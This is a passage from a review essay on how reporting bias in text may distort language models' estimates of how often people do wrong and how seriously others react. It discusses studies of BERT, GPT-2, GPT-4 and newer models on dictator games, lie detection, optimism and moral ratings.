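- If Q is true, the writer will tend to leave it out.
- If Q is false, the writer will tend to say what is true instead.

The second assumption comes from a principle against misleading the reader by omission, which Sorower and colleagues add to Grice's maxims. In their example, a news report mentions "an Egyptian-born Canadian". Readers would otherwise assume that a man born in Egypt was an Egyptian citizen, so the reporter has to say that he was not. Under these assumptions, when a text doesn't mention Q, that is a sign that Q is true.

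These rules can be broken, and each has a weight. The probability of a combination of facts and mentions is proportional to e raised to the sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies. The program estimates the unmentioned facts, adjusts the weights to fit those estimates, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much.

In the invented example from earlier, suppose writers mention all 1,000 promises when people make them, but report only 9.5 as kept and 25 as broken, leaving the outcome of the other 965.5 unstated. A learner who counts only the stated outcomes will conclude that people keep about 28% of their promises. A learner who assumes that people kept their promises unless the writer says otherwise will arrive at 97.5%, which is much closer to the true 95%. This assumption is a default expectation, meaning what someone assumes about conduct when nothing is said about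 it.

Sorower and colleagues trained the program on 56 football games from a news archive and tested it on 55 others. It filled in every missing result that the correct rules could have supplied, while a version that treated omissions as random filled in half of them. News about ship hijackings also fitted the model. Of 41 stories, 16 gave both the country of the ship's owner and the country whose flag it flew, and in 14 of those the countries differed. Citizenship fitted less well. Only six articles gave both a person's birthplace and citizenship, and four of them gave the same country for both, though readers could have inferred the citizenship from the birthplace. All these samples are small, and facts about football are unusually regular.

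When writers leave out too much, a program can mistake a tendency for a law. In one simulation, the training stories never gave a complete record of a game. The program still reconstructed 41% of the test games in full, but one of the rules it learned was that the home team always wins. A learner of norms could similarly turn "people usually tell the truth" into "people always tell the truth".

### Recovering entailment from redundant sentences

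One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, as "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that anyone with a perfect language model could identify such pairs from its probabilities alone, provided that the people who wrote its corpus were what they call Gricean speakers. These speakers weigh how much a text tells the listener against the effort of producing it:

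probability of a text ∝ exp(α × information − cost)

Here α is a positive number that sets how much weight the speaker gives to information. A sentence that follows from what the speaker has already said adds no information but still takes effort, so it should be rare. Long sentences are rare as well, however, so rarity alone does not prove redundancy. The theorem gets round this by using plain repetition, which never adds information, as a yardstick. Sentence x entails sentence y exactly when

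p(x, then y) ÷ p(x, then stop) = p(y, then y again) ÷ p(y, then stop)

Suppose speakers repeat "I have a cat" once for every 1,000 times they say it and stop. Suppose they also add "I have a cat" after "I have two cats" once for every 1,000 times they stop at "I have two cats". The addition is then as redundant as a repetition, and "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". It does not entail "One is orange", which speakers might add 200 times for every 1,000 stops but would hardly ever say twice in a row.

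The proof requires a model that gives the exact probability of every text, including odd ones such as immediate repetitions. It also assumes that listeners absorb everything the first time. Merrill and colleagues estimated that a learner who simply counted sentences would need about 10 billion sentences to test pairs of four-word sentences, roughly as many as in the training data of the language model GPT-3. For ten-word sentences, the learner would need about ten million times as many. In an artificial language with seven possible utterances, the test separated entailed pairs from others better than chance. Merrill and colleagues later issued a correction because pairs of sentences that almost contradict each other can also satisfy the equation.

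A more general result in the same paper is probably more relevant to norms. In principle, any relation of meaning can be recovered from text, as long as a difference in meaning changes the probability of at least one text. The proof does not provide a method for doing so. By analogy, a learner could tell two societies with different norms apart only if people in one would write something more often than people in the other. An excuse that makes sense in only one of the societies would be enough.

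Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. It detected entailment better than chance on four general collections of sentence pairs, but only after they reversed its direction, because sentences entailed by the preceding text were more likely than other sentences, not less. The original direction worked better for a few constructions, such as sentences with "and" and "or".

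To find out why, they looked for redundancy in real text by checking whether the last of six consecutive sentences followed from the first five. It did in 0.24% of cases on Wikipedia, 0.5% in restaurant and shop reviews, and 1.88% in one collection of news. They estimated that Gricean speakers would produce such a sentence at most a few times in 100,000, far less often than this. About 44% of the redundant sentences repeated something, often for emphasis, and about 36% were summaries or conclusions. One reviewer described watery, salty oysters and then added, "Fairly disappointed in the oysters."

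Allowing for inattentive listeners, who need to hear things twice, did not explain the reversal. People's use of explanations and conclusions might explain it, but Merrill, Wu and colleagues give only a preliminary account of how, and the reversal may instead come from errors in the models' probability estimates. If people do like to state conclusions, moral verdicts may be more common in text than the maxim of quantity would suggest. After describing how a man emptied his mother's bank account, a writer may well add that it was a rotten thing to do, although every reader already thinks so. Such verdicts would mostly follow accounts of wrongs, because people rarely write about ordinary conduct.

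### Inferring a rule from a few examples

A learner who has found several breaches of a norm still has to work out how far the norm extends. The rule against stealing, for example, forbids people to steal but does not require them to prevent every theft. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that children could use the size principle, which favours the narrowest rule that fits the examples, to learn such limits from little evidence.

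Suppose a learner is unsure whether a rule forbids only causing harm or also failing to prevent it. Assume that half of all breaches of the broader rule are failures to prevent harm. The learner then sees four breaches, all of which involve causing harm. This pattern is certain under the narrow rule but has only a 1 in 16 chance under the broader one (½ × ½ × ½ × ½), so a learner who began with no preference should now favour the narrow rule by 16 to 1.

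People seem to need even less evidence than that. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that participants needed only one example of someone intentionally causing an outcome to infer that the rule did not cover merely allowing it. They suggest that people expect this of a new rule because most rules they already know work the same way. Learners also have to decide whom a rule binds. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, argue that people can learn, without any tribal bias, that a norm applies only to one group.

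Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, asked what people conclude about acts that no rule mentions. People might apply the natural liberty principle, which permits whatever no rule forbids, or the opposite, the residual prohibition principle, which permits only what a rule allows. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the experiment with 80 adults, who read about a farm with four barns and a book of rules for its mice. The book's only two rules were about the red and yellow barns, and participants rated whether a mouse could visit the green barn, from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible).

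| The two rules | Average rating for the green barn |
|---|---|
| Mice are allowed to visit the red and yellow barns | 1.93 |
| Mice must not visit the red and yellow barns | 5.74 |

How adults interpreted the silence about the green barn depended on the form of the other rules. When the rules instead obliged mice to visit the red and yellow barns, another 40 adults gave the green barn an average of 4.02, not reliably different from the middle of the scale. By contrast, in *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), a study of 120 children aged four to six, those who had learned only prohibitions tended to treat the unmentioned act as forbidden too, until about age five.

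A large corpus contains some rules that list what is forbidden and others that list what is allowed. Criminal codes mostly list what people must not do, while a visitor's pass may list the rooms its holder can enter. To tell whether an unlisted act is allowed, a learner would have to know which kind of list omits it, and for most everyday acts there is no list.

### Premises that fail for moral norms

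Sorower and colleagues assume that writers speak up when silence would mislead the reader. But people who have done wrong often want to mislead. An embezzler who writes an annual report relies on readers to assume that the accounts are honest. If people reported only 1 in 100 of their broken promises, the same rate as for kept ones, a learner that treats unreported promises as kept would estimate that people keep 99.95% of their promises. The assumption is safer for journalism, which usually covers other people's wrongs, than for memoirs or company reports.

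The theorem about entailment has a different limitation, because entailment allows no exceptions but moral norms do. "He promised to come" does not entail that he should have come, since his child may have fallen ill that morning. The equation would therefore not detect the norm of keeping promises even with a perfect model and perfectly Gricean speakers.

In the experiment with the mice, participants knew that the book had only two rules and that an experienced older mouse taught them. The size principle also needs examples that fairly represent the breaches of a rule. Writers choose striking examples, and may well be more likely to report someone who starts a fire than someone who smells smoke and does nothing. If they reported failures to prevent harm at only a tenth of the rate for causing it, four reports of people causing harm would favour the narrow rule by only about 1.5 to 1, instead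 of 16 to 1. A learner who ignored the difference in reporting rates would be far too confident that standing by is allowed.

All the indirect traces also depend on assumptions that writers expect their readers to share, and those assumptions may be wrong. The slaveholders' newspaper advertisements presuppose that one human being can own another, just as "she forgot to give the ladder back" presupposes that borrowers should return things. A learner who identified every presupposition correctly would recover both norms, but the form of the sentences would not show which one to reject.

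## How common wrongdoing looks to a language model

Reporting bias should affect a language model's estimates of how often people behave well or badly more directly than it affects anything else the model learns about morality, because corpora mention thefts but seldom the rate at which people commit them. Some early models did give violent crime far too much weight. The few relevant studies of chatbots tend to suggest the opposite error, that chatbots overestimate how generous people are. Nobody seems to have directly measured chatbots' estimates of how common everyday wrongdoing is.

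### Three ways to read a model's view

A researcher could test how honest a model predicts people will be when they find a wallet in several ways. They could give the model the words "She found a wallet and" and compare the probabilities of "kept" and "returned" as the next word. They could ask it what percentage of people return a wallet, or have it write a hundred stories about lost wallets and count how often the finder keeps the money.

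The three answers can easily differ. Word probabilities depend on phrasing as well as conduct. A writer may say that the finder "returned" the wallet, "handed" it in or "took" it to the police, so the probability of an honest ending is split among several words. When a model states a percentage, it can draw on surveys and official statistics, which give the rates that stories leave out. Its own stories will probably follow the habits of fiction, where a lost wallet tends to lead to trouble, even if the model can state the real rate accurately.

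The way a program picks words from the model's probabilities also affects how common wrongdoing looks. If a model gives the honest ending a probability of 60%, and the program always picks the most probable ending, everyone who finds a wallet in its stories will be honest. Post-training can also change the three readings separately. For example, raters may reward cautious answers to questions about percentages without seeing any stories about wallets.

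### Murder and breathing in early models

Shwartz and Choi repeated Gordon and Van Durme's comparison of murder and breathing with BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in a missing word in a sentence, and GPT-2, which predicts the next word. The three models date from 2018 and 2019, and none had gone through post-training. The test covered 20 things that people do or that happen to them: thinking, breathing, blinking, eating, sleeping, working, exercising, marrying, divorcing, dying, and being born, named, abused, injured, raped, killed, arrested, adopted, murdered or abandoned.

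Shwartz and Choi used American figures to estimate how often each thing actually happens in a life of 78.54 years. At 23,040 breaths a day, a person takes about 660 million. One death in 229 is a murder, which gives a rate of 0.00437 per person. They measured corpus frequencies by counting verbs after "person is" in the Google data that Gordon and Van Durme had used. They gave BERT and RoBERTa four templates, "The person is ___.", "The person ___.", "People are ___." and "All people ___.", and kept each verb's highest score across the four. They then scaled the scores from each source to add up to 1.

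They measured each source's distance from reality with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = the sum, over all actions, of true share × ln(true share ÷ estimated share)

A perfect match would score zero. The web text scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both 3.77. Shwartz and Choi concluded that the models amplify the bias in their corpus, mainly by overestimating very rare events.

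Their appendix gives the scores behind this conclusion, and murder and breathing come out as follows.

| Source | Murder | Breathing | Ratio | Ratio without "killed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.0299 | 0.00351 | 8.5 | 1.1 |
| BERT | 0.0515 | 0.0204 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| RoBERTa | 0.0788 | 0.00811 | 9.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00134 | 0.000289 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

People take about 150 billion breaths for every murder, so every source is far off, but only RoBERTa has a higher ratio than the web text. The ratios also depend on a doubtful choice, which was to count "killed" as a synonym of "murdered", although people are also killed in accidents and wars. Shwartz and Choi seem to have added up the scores of synonyms, and the appendix lists "killed" separately, so its score can be subtracted. The last column shows that without "killed", breathing scores higher than murder in BERT and GPT-2.

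Breathing is a poor comparison for murder because no writer could mention it in proportion to 660 million breaths, and nobody would want a model to expect the word that often. Marriage is a fairer comparison because it also happens to people only a few times, if at all. The appendix's figures give about 380 marriages for each murder. The web text has about 0.2 mentions of marriage for each mention of murder (with "killed" included), and the models' scores give ratios of 0.5 for GPT-2, 1.0 for BERT and 2.9 for RoBERTa. All three models' ratios are far below the real one, but closer to it than the web text's. Part of the improvement may come from the template, since "The person is married" describes a lasting state as well as a wedding.

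The divergences are less informative than they look. They weight each action by its true share, and thinking, breathing and blinking make up about 89% of the true total. Murder's share is less than two in a trillion, so a model's score for it has almost no direct effect. The largest item, 50,000 thoughts a day, is hardly a measurement, because it is unclear where one thought ends and the next begins. Some rarer items are very wrong. For example, the appendix uses the annual number of arrests per person, 0.03, as the lifetime number, which would be about 2.5 at that rate.

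BERT's published divergence of 3.77 also contradicts the appendix, where its scores give about 1.7. Either the published figure or the scores must be wrong, and the lower value would make BERT more accurate than the web text. RoBERTa and GPT-2 scored zero for blinking, which would make their divergences infinite, and their published values fit the appendix only if the calculation left blinking out. The claim that models amplify the bias is therefore poorly supported.

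The conclusion that these models overestimated violence is much safer. BERT ranked "killed" as the most probable ending for "The person is ___.", at 7.5%, just ahead of "married" at 6.6%. Shwartz and Choi suggest that BERT overestimates dying because its training text included Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people, and that RoBERTa overestimates murders and arrests because it learned from the web. Both explanations are plausible, but Shwartz and Choi did not test them by changing the training text. Their appendix even gives dying a lower score for BERT (3.7%) than for the web text (15.5%).

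Shwartz and Choi also looked at what models predict will happen next. Given "The man received a parking ticket. As a result," an early model called GPT continued in one run that he had to pay for the ticket. Two sizes of GPT-2 wrote that he was arrested. These are only examples, and other settings produced milder endings. To measure this systematically, they used a test called COPA, in which a model chooses the likelier of two causes or effects. The best model was right 61% of the time, compared with 55% for always choosing the more common answer.

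Adding disconfirmed expectations, such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite", lowered four of the five models' scores by one to six points. The models responded to related words but often missed the negation. They accepted a statement that a cook had run out of onions and yet, surprisingly, had dry eyes, because onions are associated with watering eyes. Models from 2026 are much better at such tasks, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

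### Impossible events and unlikely ones

Pretrained models are better at recognising impossible events than unlikely ones, and crimes are possible but usually unlikely. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Carina Kauf, Anna Ivanova and colleagues gave five pretrained models pairs of sentences and checked which sentence each model scored as more probable. When one event was possible and the other impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", the models scored the possible one higher in 93% to 98% of pairs. When one was likely and the other unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", they scored the likely one higher in only 74% to 84%. People's average ratings favoured the possible event in 100% of pairs and the likely event in 95%.

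Reporting bias could explain the difference. Hardly anyone writes about laptops that buy teachers, so impossible events are clearly rarer in text than possible ones. But unlikely events do happen, and writers choose them because they are unlikely. A child scolding the principal makes a better story than a principal scolding a child, and at most two of the five models preferred the version in which the principal scolds the child.

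But the gap between the likely and unlikely sentences was also about half as large in people's own ratings, so the task was harder. The models' scores also depended heavily on the words themselves. A sentence and its reversal use the same words, and the models tended to score both high or both low. Among the likely and unlikely pairs, the correlation between the two scores reached 0.95 for BERT, whereas people's ratings of the two versions showed no reliable correlation. Rare words and long sentences lowered most of the models' scores, whatever the event. A model may therefore give "The clerk embezzled the funds" a low probability because "embezzled" is a rare word, whether or not it treats embezzlement as uncommon.

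The gap in word probabilities also appeared when the researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise plausible sentences from the numbers inside each model. The classifiers did as well as could be expected on impossible events in the later stages of the models' processing, but they generally fell short on unlikely ones. So a better way of reading the models would probably not remove the whole gap.

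### When chatbots estimate what people do

The closest thing to a direct test of a model's stated estimates uses the dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much, if any, to give to another, who has no say. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, collected the instructions from 108 such experiments in 12 countries. They asked GPT-4 to imagine 1,000 people facing each one and estimate how many would make each choice.

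GPT-4 overestimated how generous people were. In the 94 standard games, players gave away 30.6% of the money on average, and GPT-4's estimate was 42.4%. It overestimated giving in 74 of the games.

| Amount given | Actual share of players | GPT-4's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

Six other experiments gave players only a selfish or a generous option and were identical except for the verb that described the choice. When the verb was "steal", 71% of players stole, while GPT-4 predicted that 45% would. Although the instructions called it stealing, keeping an experimenter's money in a game is much milder than theft.

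GPT-4 was too optimistic about how much people give in dictator games, whereas reporting bias in its simplest form predicts that text should make selfishness look too common. Capraro and colleagues suggest that the optimism comes either from the training text or from post-training with human ratings, but they could not tell which. Ignorance of the research seems an unlikely cause, because a review of 616 dictator games had already found average giving of 28.3%, and GPT-4 was no more accurate for experiments published before 2021, around when its training data ended, than for later ones. The published version of the study, *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models’ ability to predict* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025), reports that the later model GPT-4o was also too optimistic.

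People make the reverse mistake about dishonesty, overestimating how common it is. Jareef Martuza and colleagues ran 11 experiments in which participants could lie anonymously for money, and asked them to estimate how many others would lie. According to *People overestimate the actual dishonesty of others*, their guesses were too high by an average of 13.6 percentage points, across 31 comparisons and 8,126 participants. Managers also overestimated real misconduct such as insurance fraud and theft at work.

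This complicates any explanation based on the corpus. People who think others are dishonest presumably say so in writing, so a model that overestimated how common lying is might have learned this from writers' opinions rather than from an excess of stories about liars. No one seems to have published a study of how language models answer Martuza's questions.

Existing tests with similar questions tend not to measure how common wrongdoing is. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) asked models what portion of people would agree with a rule of thumb, a short written judgment of an action. The answers ranged from under 1% to over 90%. This question concerns an injunctive norm (what people approve of) rather than a descriptive one (what people do). For example, nearly everyone may agree that it is rude to be late, even though many of them may still be late.

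*Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026) compares models' safety ratings of neighbourhoods in Chicago and Los Angeles with crime data. In both cities, every model gave lower ratings to neighbourhoods with more homicides, so the models had learned something real about where crime happens. But they also rated areas with a larger share of Black residents as less safe than other areas with similar crime rates. Uneven news coverage of crime across neighbourhoods could produce this pattern, and so could prejudice in what people write about those places. The ratings also show only how neighbourhoods rank, so a model could order them all correctly while overestimating the number of murders in each one tenfold.

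### Guessing who is lying

Knowing how often people lie in a situation helps in judging whether a particular person is lying. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock had people and models make nearly 1,000 such judgments. People judged 59% to 64% of the messages true, depending on the instructions, while models judged 67% to 99% true. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025), which covers 4,800 judgments by eight models, reports that newer models that reason before they answer judge fewer messages true than earlier models did, but still more than people did.

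The setting can reverse this trust. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash statements by real people. The preprint reports that the model judged 71.7% of statements about friends to be honest, but judged more than three quarters of people questioned about cheating to be lying. Its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the mix of honest and dishonest people was realistic, since a model that judges nearly everyone to be lying will usually be wrong if most people are honest.

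Reporting bias might cause this sort of mistake. Interrogations that reach the news or a crime novel usually involve somebody guilty, while people rarely write up an interview that cleared an honest student. However, Markowitz and Levine did not examine the training text, and a model may label someone a liar because the conversation is about cheating. Even if a model labels most statements as true, that does not prove it treats lying as rare, because it may have a high threshold of evidence for labeling a statement a lie.

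### People as models act them out

Researchers also have models play the part of people in economic games. This is a form of the third reading, what people do in a model's own output, though a game needs less drama than a story. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a study by Mei and colleagues in which models behaved more cooperatively and altruistically than the median person. By contrast, *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) reports that models matched human cooperation well.

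Both results can be right, because a simulated population may match people on average and still misrepresent individuals. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), groups of models reproduced the overall course of cooperation in a repeated game, but the models often differed less from one another than people do. The models' choices also usually cluster around a single value in the many games where human choices cluster around several.

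The difference matters a great deal when estimating how common wrongdoing is. In the dictator games above, players gave about 30% on average, and more than a third gave nothing. A simulated population in which everybody gives 30% matches that average but includes nobody who keeps all the money, so anyone using it to estimate how many people behave selfishly would get zero.

None of these games shows how often people misbehave in the stories that models write. Counting would be easy, but the result would need a careful comparison. Stories by human authors also contain far more murders than real life does, so a model that matched their rate would be imitating fiction correctly.

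### Whether post-training adds optimism

Developers use post-training to make a model helpful and agreeable, which might also make the model expect better behavior from people. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models before and after post-training. They gave each model the rules and history of a game that a person had played, then measured the probability it assigned to each of the person's possible next moves, such as accepting or rejecting an offer. The games lasted several rounds and included bargaining, haggling over a price and the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate.

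The pretrained models predicted people's 10,050 decisions better than their post-trained versions in 213 comparisons, and worse in 22. But the post-trained versions usually did better in one-round games (57 comparisons to 14) and in the opening round of the longer games where the researchers could check this. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training teaches models to predict conduct that people endorse, and makes them worse at predicting the bluffing and retaliation that develop as a game goes on.

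The measurements do not show that post-trained models predict nicer behavior, though that is a plausible reading. The comparisons used correlations, which ignore the overall level of a prediction. A model that put the chance of cooperation 20 points too high for every decision would score as well as an accurate one. "Normative" can also mean either what game theory prescribes or what people approve of. In the one-round games, the post-trained models came closer to the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, that means betraying the other player, which raters would be unlikely to approve of.

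Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, set out to measure optimism itself. They asked 16 models about 60 situations, such as whether someone would pass an exam, and requested the probability of the good outcome and of the bad outcome separately. Their score is the following:

skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad))

They call a positive skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Fourteen models were optimistic, and the two exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. After post-training, the score rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama models and fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen models.

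However, the formula simplifies to P(good) + P(bad) − 100, which does not measure optimism because exchanging the two answers leaves the score unchanged. A model that gives success 20% and failure 80% scores zero, although its estimates are pessimistic. Estimates of 70% for success and 15% for failure score −15, which counts as pessimistic even though they favor success. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored +13.1 because its estimates averaged 57.3% for good outcomes and 55.8% for bad ones. Cho and Koshiyama describe this as inflating both, not as optimism in one direction.

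The scores show that many models give too much probability to whichever outcome the question mentions, and that post-training changes this tendency differently in different model families. This tendency could easily distort an estimate of moral frequency. A model might estimate that 40% of people would cheat on a test and, when asked separately, that 75% would not. A researcher who asked only the first question would get a cheating rate of 40%, while one who asked only the second would infer a rate of 25%.

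It is still unclear whether post-training makes models too optimistic about how people behave. GPT-4's errors in the dictator games fit this idea, but the researchers had no version of GPT-4 without post-training to compare it with.

### What a proper test would measure

A good test would start with acts whose true frequency is known from a source other than text. Martuza's experiments would work well because they give both the share of people who lied and the share that others expected to lie. Researchers could ask a model the same question and report whether its estimate was too high or too low, alongside the human error of 13.6 points. They would also need some new experiments, in case the model had memorised the published results. They should ask both how many people would lie and how many would tell the truth, to catch models that give higher estimates for whichever behaviour the question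 names.

The choice of acts matters most for distinguishing reporting bias from general cynicism or optimism. A cynical model would overestimate how common every kind of wrongdoing is, and an optimistic one would underestimate it. Reporting bias should lead a model to overestimate serious, visible wrongs such as murder, and to underestimate petty or hidden wrongs as well as everyday decency.

Researchers would then have to take all three readings from the same model before and after post-training. They could separate the two causes if the pretrained version's errors followed the reporting rates of the acts in its corpus, and post-training moved the estimates in one direction regardless of those rates. This requires a model whose training text is public and a count of the events in that text, since counting single words would repeat the problem with "killed". For wrongs that people conceal,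 such as tax evasion, the true rate is uncertain. Experiments with anonymous lying may be the best available substitute, because researchers can work out how many people in a group lied without identifying who did.

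## How serious wrongdoing looks to a language model

People tend to write about wrongs that were serious or that somebody reacted to, so a language model may learn to expect outrage at things most people let pass. In the fullest study of the question, six models predicted more punishment for everyday wrongs than people did, although some of the models judged the acts themselves about as wrong as people did. Nobody has traced this harshness to training text, and it has several other possible explanations.

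### Badness and reaction

Moral severity includes both how bad people judge an act to be and what reaction they expect it to draw. The two do not always rise together. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) reports an experiment at two railway stations in Cologne, where actors dropped either an empty coffee cup or a large paper bag of rubbish on the platform in front of a passenger standing alone. Travellers in a separate survey judged the bag worse and thought it deserved a stronger reprimand, but passengers spoke up about equally often, in 14.9% of cases for the cup and 14.4% for the bag. Of the travellers who said they would be bothered but stay silent, 60% said they feared the litterer would retaliate.

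Someone who knew only how passengers reacted to littering might think it was acceptable, while someone who knew only what the passengers thought of it would expect far more reprimands. A model can likewise be right about one part of severity and wrong about the other.

### How the selection works

Small white lies are generally more common than serious ones, according to *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars*. Writers have nothing to tell about most white lies, because nobody notices or minds them. A lie that ended a friendship makes a story, which usually includes the quarrel.

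Suppose people tell 900 white lies and 100 serious ones. Somebody reacts to 20 of the white lies and 50 of the serious ones. Writers describe half of the lies that drew a reaction and 1% of the rest, regardless of how serious the lie was.

| Invented figures | White lies | Serious lies |
|---|---|---|
| Lies told | 900 | 100 |
| Lies that drew a reaction | 20 (2%) | 50 (50%) |
| In text, with a reaction | 10 | 25 |
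| In text, without a reaction | 8.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of lies in text that drew a reaction | 53% | 98% |

Serious lies make up 10% of lies in life but 58% of those in text, even though the writers chose which lies to include only by the reactions to them. Text exaggerates reactions to white lies the most. In life, one in 45 white lies upsets someone, but in text more than half do.

The excess of serious lies matters most when a question is vague. A model that has learned mostly from serious lies may answer too harshly when asked how bad it is to lie. If the question describes a man who tells his aunt that he likes her scarf, the model can tell from the description that the lie is minor. But even accounts of lies this small would too often describe someone getting angry. If this argument is right, models will overestimate people's reactions to wrongs, especially minor ones, but will judge fairly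 well how bad a clearly described act is.

Some evidence suggests that people gossip more about serious wrongs. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020), 257 Dutch adults reported norm violations over two weeks. Participants told somebody else about the act in 44.1% of cases, confronted the offender in 35.4% and avoided the offender in 34.8%. The more wrong they thought the act, the more likely they were to gossip about it and the less likely to confront the offender. If writers choose their subjects as gossips do, serious wrongs will be overrepresented in text. The invented example is simplified because it treats all reactions alike, whereas a serious wrong may lead to more gossip and fewer confrontations. The study also covers only violations that people noticed and bothered to record, so it probably overstates how often people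 react to the pettiest wrongs.

### A moral score from word contexts

Researchers looked for judgements of badness inside language models before chatbots were common. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) worked with BERT, a model trained on books and Wikipedia. They used a version trained further to compare sentences. It turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, and sentences with related meanings get similar lists.

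They chose 54 verbs, from "murder" and "steal" to "smile" and "congratulate", and put each into questions such as "Should I steal?" They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points differs most. This direction accounted for 25.64% of the variation among the verbs and ran roughly from bad acts to good ones. The moral score of any new phrase is its position along that direction:

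score = u · m

Here u is the phrase's list of numbers, m is the moral direction, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Schramowski and colleagues rescaled the scores so that "killing people" got −1.

The scores correlated well with the answers of 29 students (0.78) and of 234 people online (0.79). A few phrases fitted badly, however.

| Phrase | BERT's score | Students | People online |
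|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Harming animals | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Stealing money | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

BERT's score for "killing time" shows that the method captures more than the verb. But the method also scores eating meat close to stealing money and rates helping old people as barely good. When Schramowski and colleagues had BERT fill the gap in "Helping old people is a ___ behaviour", its top prediction was "dangerous".

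These scores depend on the contexts in which words occur, because BERT learned from those contexts. A phrase will score badly if its words usually appear near words for harm, whatever people think of the act. Reporting bias could make this worse, because few people write about eating meat without incident, while articles on slaughter and disease often mention meat. This explanation is a guess, since Schramowski and colleagues did not examine the passages behind the scores.

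The method is also weaker evidence about severity than it seems, because the human scores come from yes-or-no answers and so measure agreement. If everyone answered no to "Should I steal a pen?", stealing a pen would get a human score of −1.0, the same as murder. The correlation with people's answers also depended on the choice of verbs. With randomly chosen verbs, it was moderate at best and sometimes disappeared. Schramowski and colleagues had picked many of their verbs because earlier work placed them at the good or bad extreme, so the researchers supplied part of the moral distinction themselves.

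In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven pretrained models and their post-trained versions. They averaged each model's internal activations over scenarios of one kind, such as cruelty, and subtracted the average for other scenarios. The resulting directions separated Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, and pushing a model's activations along a direction changed its answers to moral questions. The directions already existed after pretraining, and post-training altered some of them. These results show that models can learn from text to distinguish kinds of wrongdoing, but not that they learn how serious each wrong is.

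### Ratings of minor and grave wrongs

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 language models to rate 116 short scenes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and compared the results with a survey of Americans published in 2015. On average, the models rated cruelty, unfairness and violations of liberty as more serious than the survey respondents did, and disloyalty, disobedience and breaches of sanctity as less serious.

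This does not look like a general effect of selection. Novels and newspapers are full of betrayal, so such an effect should make betrayal look worse too. The survey also included harmless oddities, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone. Most models rated these close to 0, so they did not treat every departure from custom as a wrong. Only the models from Meta and xAI rated the oddities at least as severely as people did.

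Kirgis could not identify the cause. Models from the same company resembled one another, which suggests that post-training matters, but companies also differ in the text they use for pretraining. One possible cause, Kirgis suggests, is that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly.

Other comparisons found harsher ratings. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes research led by Matthew Grizzard, in which 940 people and two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, rated 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better.

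Selection might explain the errors about both good and bad acts, since the good deeds that reach text are probably better than most. But a simpler explanation is that the models used the scale crudely. Across the 60 situations, one gave nine different scores and the other 16, whereas people's averages took 57 different values. Averaging also makes people look milder. If 70% of people rate an insult at −4 and 30% rate it at −1, their average is −3.1. A model that gives the most common rating, −4, will seem harsher than people even though most of them chose the same rating.

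A model's moral ratings can also correlate highly with people's without reflecting what an act involves. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested this with small changes of wording. People approved of someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves, with an average rating of 2.56, but the rating fell to −0.32 when the person paid off debts before buying food for their children. With the same change, GPT-4o-mini's rating rose slightly, from 3.7 to 3.81. Text usually presents paying debts as a virtue, and the model's ratings seem to follow that association. BERT's score for eating meat shows the same weakness, though here it made a doubtful act look good.

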